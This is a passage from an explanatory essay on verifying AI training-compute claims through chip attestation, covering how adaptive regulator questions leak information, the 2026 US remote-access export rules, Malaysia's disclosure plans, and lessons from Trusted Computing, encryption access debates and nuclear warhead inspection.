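| 3 | 1.33 × 10²⁵ | No | 1.33 × 10²⁵ to 3.16 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 2.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 1.33 × 10²⁵ to 2.05 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 1.65 × 10²⁵ | No | 1.65 × 10²⁵ to 2.05 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 1.84 × 10²⁵ | No | 1.84 × 10²⁵ to 2.05 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 | 1.95 × 10²⁵ | No | 1.95 × 10²⁵ to 2.05 × 10²⁵ |

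After *n* questions, the top of the range exceeds the bottom by a factor of

10^(3/2ⁿ)

The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is 1.11 after six questions and 1.055 after seven, so after seven questions the regulator can locate any run in the original range to within 10%, even though all seven proofs were zero-knowledge.

The regulator narrows the range so quickly because it sees each answer before choosing the next threshold. If it had to choose all its thresholds in advance, it would need 72 to guarantee a range that narrow.

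An answer discloses less when the regulator can already guess it. If the regulator thinks that the answer is "yes" with probability *p*, the answer carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

which is one bit when *p* is 50% and 0.08 bits when *p* is 99%. A year of monthly checks on a company that almost certainly complies therefore adds up to less than one bit. Routine compliance questions cost the company very little, while a search like the one in the table extracts nearly the maximum each time.

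Totals can also reveal facts that no single report contains. Suppose the neutral verifier reports that 9,800 chips passed, and later that 8,600 passed outside Dublin. The difference, 1,200, gives the size of the Dublin site. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that someone who can ask for enough such totals can reconstruct almost an entire database, unless the answers contain a good deal of random error.

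Limiting each regulator to one question would not be enough either, because seven regulators could each ask one and pool the answers. Jurisdictions have already set different thresholds for their own reasons. The EU's is 10²⁵ operations, and the revoked US order used 10²⁶.

### What a refusal discloses

A company may want to stop answering when the questions become intrusive. But a refusal can be informative too. Suppose the regulator thinks that 5% of companies have broken a limit, that 90% of those would refuse to answer, and that 5% of honest companies would also refuse. After a refusal, the probability that the company broke the limit is

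(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

The company can avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of questions it will refuse and refusing all of them, even when the true answer would help it. Intelligence agencies do the same when they neither confirm nor deny anything about a subject.

A regulator can't accept that policy for its central questions, since every cheat would adopt it. Baker and colleagues mention that the verifier could presume a substantive violation when a party won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the rules could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The procedural approach seems safer for honest companies with something legitimate to hide, because the regulator can penalise the refusal without drawing conclusions about the workload. It works only if the penalty is severe enough that cheats prefer to answer.

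### Joining attestations to customs and power records

The company may have agreed to prove only that its latest run took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the government also has these records:

- Customs files show that the company imported 10,000 H100s.
- The electricity supplier's records show that the site drew about 15 megawatts from 3 to 31 January and much less before and after.
- The firmware checks show that 9,800 of the chips were working.

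A busy H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so roughly 9,800 busy chips would draw 15 megawatts. At the rate used in earlier sections, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations in those 29 days. This estimate is rough, and full power doesn't prove that the chips were training a model. But it is much more precise than the answer the company agreed to give, and the company can't withhold it because the other records belong to someone else.

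Malaysia plans to collect several of these records, as Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, and the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants to know where each data centre is and who is behind it. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that he later limited the GPU disclosures to chips under US export controls. His ministry is also gathering information about the data centres' customers, especially those based in China.

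Malaysia also intends to use the electricity figures to charge data centres for capacity that they reserve but don't use. Johari said that US authorities could always ask his government for confirmation, so information that a company gives only to Malaysia may reach the US government as well.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* doubts that the plan would catch smugglers, because chips vary in how much power they draw and the plan lacks physical audits. The Vanguard USA relays the Tom's Hardware argument that counting chips from electricity use alone is "virtually impossible". This is a fair criticism of electricity records as evidence of smuggling, but it is less reassuring for a company worried about its secrets, because anyone who has the import records doesn't need to count chips from their power use.

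### The Trusted Computing dispute

In the early 2000s, critics of attestation warned that it would spread beyond its original purpose. The Trusted Computing Group and its predecessor wanted to put security chips in ordinary computers, and Microsoft announced plans for software, then called Palladium, that would use them. Supporters presented the technology as protection against viruses. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" because the chip would also protect software from the computer's owner.

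Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, described how a music company could send songs only to players that attested to enforcing its rules. In another of his examples, Word could encrypt documents so that only Microsoft's programs could open them, and a law firm that wanted to switch to other software would need permission from everyone who had sent it documents. He also described how a court could order a software company to delete a defamatory paper from other people's machines. His main concern was that whoever controlled the infrastructure would become very powerful.

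Some opponents proposed *owner override*, which would let a person sitting at a computer make it attest to software it wasn't running. Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused, for a reason that also applies to the running example, where the company owns the chips. If owners can make a chip sign false statements, the regulator learns nothing from the statements it signs.

The critics were partly right. Microsoft shipped only a small part of its plan, the chips became best known for disk encryption, and music companies never used them to take control of home computers. But attestation is now used in the way the critics feared. Banking apps can use it to reject a phone on which the owner has installed a different operating system, and some online games require a security chip to help keep out cheats. Once enough devices could attest, each bank or game company could make its own rule without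 the chip designers' agreement.

### The remote-access rules of November 2026

US export controls on AI chips used to depend mostly on where a chip was going and who was buying it. Since 19 November 2026, they have also depended on who uses it. When the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced the change, it said companies must not be able to get round the existing restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026).

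A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, the bureau's measure of a chip's power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or 8% of the chips in the running case. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low. An earlier rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

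According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The licence requirement also covers sales to a data centre whose customer, from an unrestricted country, trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The supplier may therefore also have to ask about the customers of the data centre's customers.

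The questions also continue after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed in a data centre can require a new authorisation when their use changes. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies on a significant scale have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Under one exemption, a supplier needs no licence if the restricted companies use the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", meaning software that ranks or suggests products and content, and the supplier files a report about it. The supplier therefore has to know what its customers are running, which attestation schemes try to keep private. The exemption also requires that the software do nothing else, so a data centre would face the same difficulty that the word "only" in fact (d) creates for the company.

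In January, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) made some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but that Congress hasn't passed it, so the new rule may exceed the bureau's powers. NVIDIA says it supports legislation to authorise the rules.

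It is debatable whether the purpose of the controls has widened. BIS could reasonably say that it has always wanted to keep powerful chips out of the hands of Chinese companies, and that it only needs more information to do so now. Once those companies could rent chips in Malaysia, a chip's location became a poor guide to who was using it. But this argument doesn't help a company that agreed to a location check because the check disclosed nothing about its customers. When a claim is a proxy for what a regulator cares about, the regulator will tend to ask further questions once people find a way round it, and most of the claims in the running case are proxies.

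Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) all read the new rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to answer. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the refusal as a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before going ahead, which leaves more room for other evidence. On either reading, a data centre that keeps its customers confidential will find it harder to buy chips.

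Many honest data centre operators may be unable to answer. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators, and that those who only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips. In the earlier calculation, if 60% of honest operators couldn't answer, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 5% to only 7%, which is weak support for presuming a violation. Tan would like a secure reporting system that identifies the affected facilities without exposing commercial information.

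A TEE could provide part of such a system. The data centre would upload its customer list and usage records to a program running in the TEE, which would report only whether the restricted companies' share exceeded the threshold. However, the hardware can't detect whether a customer in Singapore has a hidden owner in Shenzhen, so somebody would still have to investigate the customers.

NVIDIA is applying the remote-access rules worldwide, and its Fleet Intelligence tool, first used for fleet monitoring, is already being used for export audits. NVIDIA could therefore hold a chip's identity, its reported location and information about the people renting it, which together reveal much more than any one alone.

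### The comparison with exceptional access to encryption

Governments have long asked technology companies for *exceptional access*, a way for investigators to read encrypted messages when the law allows it. *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other security specialists, is the best-known case against it. They made three main technical objections:

- Secure systems now delete each decryption key soon after use, so a later theft exposes little. Exceptional access would require somebody to keep the means of decryption.
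- The access mechanism would make systems more complex, and complexity creates flaws.
- The stored keys would attract criminals and foreign intelligence services, who could unlock a great deal with one theft.

They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that sells worldwide can't easily refuse China what it gives the United States. Later events have supported their concerns. In 2024, American officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into US telephone companies and copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

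Attestation has a strong defence against this critique. A firmware or location check doesn't require anyone to keep a decryption key or give one to the regulator. Someone who stole a chip's signing key could lie about the chip but couldn't use the key to read the company's weights or its customers' prompts. The attestation features also exist already, so using them adds less complexity than building a new access mechanism would.

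The defence is weaker when attestation controls who receives a secret. In the attested test, an attacker with a stolen attestation key couldn't decrypt the company's weights with it, because it is only a signing key, but could use it to trick the company into encrypting them to a key the attacker controls. The manufacturer's own keys are more dangerous still, since an attacker could use them to certify any number of fake devices.

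The manufacturer also controls updates. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software that would help investigators get into a locked iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after somebody else unlocked the phone. A government could make a similar demand of NVIDIA, whose chips run only firmware it has signed. Attestation would reveal the new firmware's measurement, but if NVIDIA also listed that measurement among its approved values, a verifier would see nothing wrong.

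The table applies each objection to three of the methods.

| Objection | Firmware or location check | Test inside a TEE | Replay of a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody keeps what they would otherwise delete | Only if the verifier stores its reports | Hardly, if the TEE erases everything | Yes, checkpoints and data |
| More complexity | Little | Some | Some |
| A valuable target for thieves | Signing keys and the verifier's records | Signing keys that can unlock weights | The stored transcript and the replay site |
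| Other governments will want the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the critique does not apply to attestation of fact (a), provided that the verifier keeps few records. The critique applies well to replays, even though they involve no access key, because the company has to store thousands of copies of its model from different stages of training. A scheme in which chips stop working without a government licence would go beyond anything in the 2015 dispute, because anyone who stole the licensing key could interfere with the machines themselves.

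Exceptional access and AI attestation also differ in who bears the risk. Exceptional access would affect billions of people, most of them not suspected of anything. AI attestation mainly affects a small number of large companies, which can hire experts to examine the scheme and negotiate its terms. Their customers can't do that, which is one reason to keep prompts and customer lists out of the scheme.

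### Nuclear inspection

Arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A state that agrees to give up warheads has to prove that a sealed container holds a real one, but an inspector who measured the warhead's radiation would learn how it was built.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed the *information barrier*, a closed box containing a radiation detector and a computer, with only red and green lights on the outside. The computer checks agreed conditions, such as whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as is typical of weapons material. If every condition holds, the green light comes on and the inspector learns nothing else.

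The host worries that the box secretly records the measurements, while the inspector worries that it shows green for an empty container. Whoever last had the box alone could have tampered with it. One solution is to make many identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. The box that measured the warhead stays with the host, because its memory might contain secrets.

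A regulator who relies on a TEE faces the same problem and has fewer ways to solve it. Two governments can build a simple information barrier together from parts they both understand, but the company and the regulator have to use a GPU that neither designed. Dismantling a few samples would reveal little about a chip with tens of billions of transistors. This is a good argument for doing the most sensitive checks on simpler, purpose-built equipment, even if it is slower.

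In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids measuring the secret at all. Their paper, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, compares the object under inspection with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and reaches a set of detectors, which the host has secretly preloaded with counts. The preload is whatever a genuine warhead would leave missing from a fixed total. The numbers here are invented, with a total of 1,000:

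| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Host's secret preload | 700 | 450 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 300 | 550 |
| **Final reading** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 380 | 550 |
| **Final reading** | **1,080** | **1,000** |

The inspector sees only the final readings. If the object is genuine, they are all about 1,000, as the inspector already expected. The random variation in the readings is also the same for every design, so it reveals nothing about the design.

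The host could try to cheat by preloading detector A with 620, so that the fake gives 1,000. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors and the inspector decides which set to use on the inspected object and which on the genuine warhead. Half the time, the altered set is used on the genuine warhead and reads 920. After ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024. The proposed detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

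Members of the group tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, not on warheads. The method depends on the reference warhead being genuine, much as attestation depends on honest reference values, so inspectors might take the reference from a missile they choose. The method protects the secret only if the inspected object matches the reference. Inspecting a fake would reveal where it differed from the real warhead, which gives the host another reason not to present one.

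Even if a measurement revealed only what its designers intended, verifiers could learn more from the rest of the inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this kind of problem is why states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack it. If any monitoring thorough enough to show compliance would also leave a state too vulnerable, the states won't reach an agreement even when both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalries between the world wars and in the Cold War. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

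The argument applies to the parts of an AI treaty that cryptography doesn't protect. A test inside a TEE can hide a model's weights, but claim (b) produces a list of sites that a rival could bomb or sabotage. Inspectors who check servers for tampering would also see the building's layout and how its guards work. But satellites can already spot large data centres, so their locations may not be very secret. States have also found compromises. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' shape. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is therefore best checked separately for each claim, since a treaty could include only the claims that pass.

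### Rules that limit disclosure

The simplest protection against a search like the one with seven thresholds is a fixed list of questions. The law or treaty would state each threshold, how often the regulator may ask about it and what the answer may be used for. If the list were only agency policy, the agency could change it, as BIS changed its position on rented computing power. With a fixed list, however, the regulator can't follow up a suspicion or react quickly to a new loophole. The law could therefore allow extra questions with approval from a judge or, under a treaty, from several states. Baker and colleagues suggest similar joint approval for enforcement actions.

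A disclosure budget limits the total. For the company in the running case, one year might look like this:

| Question | Answers per year | Most they can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Did at least 98% of the listed chips pass? | 12 | 12 bits |
| (b) Were all the chips that answered within range? | 12 | 12 bits |
| (c) Did the new model score below 20? | 6 | 6 bits |
| (d) Did the quarter's accounts of computing work balance? | 4 | 4 bits |

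That makes 34 bits. But a limit on the total alone would let the regulator use all of them on one secret, so the scheme should also limit each subject, for example to two answers about the size of any one run. Two well-chosen thresholds would still leave the regulator with a range whose top is more than five times its bottom. Regulators who share answers also need to share a limit. A company could wait until the regulator has used up its questions and then cheat, so the regulator should always hold some back.

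Coarse answers disclose less than exact ones. Instead of the exact number of operations, the company could report one of three bands: below 10²⁵, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, or above. This answer reveals at most 1.6 bits of information, but the regulator gets no warning that a company is approaching a limit until the company has crossed it. Adding random error to the answers would protect the company further, but an honest company just below a threshold would sometimes fail the check.

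The verifier should delete the evidence quickly, perhaps after 90 days, and keep only the verdicts. But the regulator wants to recheck old evidence when a researcher discovers a flaw. To allow this, the company could keep an encrypted copy, and the verifier could keep a hash of it to detect changes. The company and the verifier would have to work together to reconstruct the decryption key. Deletion may also conflict with existing law, because US export rules generally require companies to keep their records for five years.

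Splitting the verifier in two can stop either half from seeing too much. Suppose the company wants to report the total power of two sites, 12 and 7 megawatts, without reporting each one. For each site it sends a random number to one body and the remainder to the other, counting in remainders after division by 100:

| Site | Sent to body A | Sent to body B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 12 MW | 63 | 49 | 112, which leaves 12 |
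| Frankfurt, 7 MW | 88 | 19 | 107, which leaves 7 |
| Total | 51 | 68 | 119, which leaves 19 |

Each body sees only numbers that look random, but the two get 19 megawatts when they combine their totals. If they collude, they can recover everything, so they should not both answer to the same minister. The company also has to deal with two bodies, and a failure at either one stops the process.

Published audits let outsiders see whether the regulator follows these rules. The regulator could record a hash of each question in a transparency log before asking it, then publish the questions and the reasons for them six months later. An auditor could compare the log with the companies' own records and notice a seventh threshold question about the same run. Publishing immediately would help cheats predict the next check, while a long delay would let abuse continue unnoticed. An audit can't make anyone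 forget what they have learned, so the law should penalize asking a question that is not on the list and bar the regulator from using the answer.
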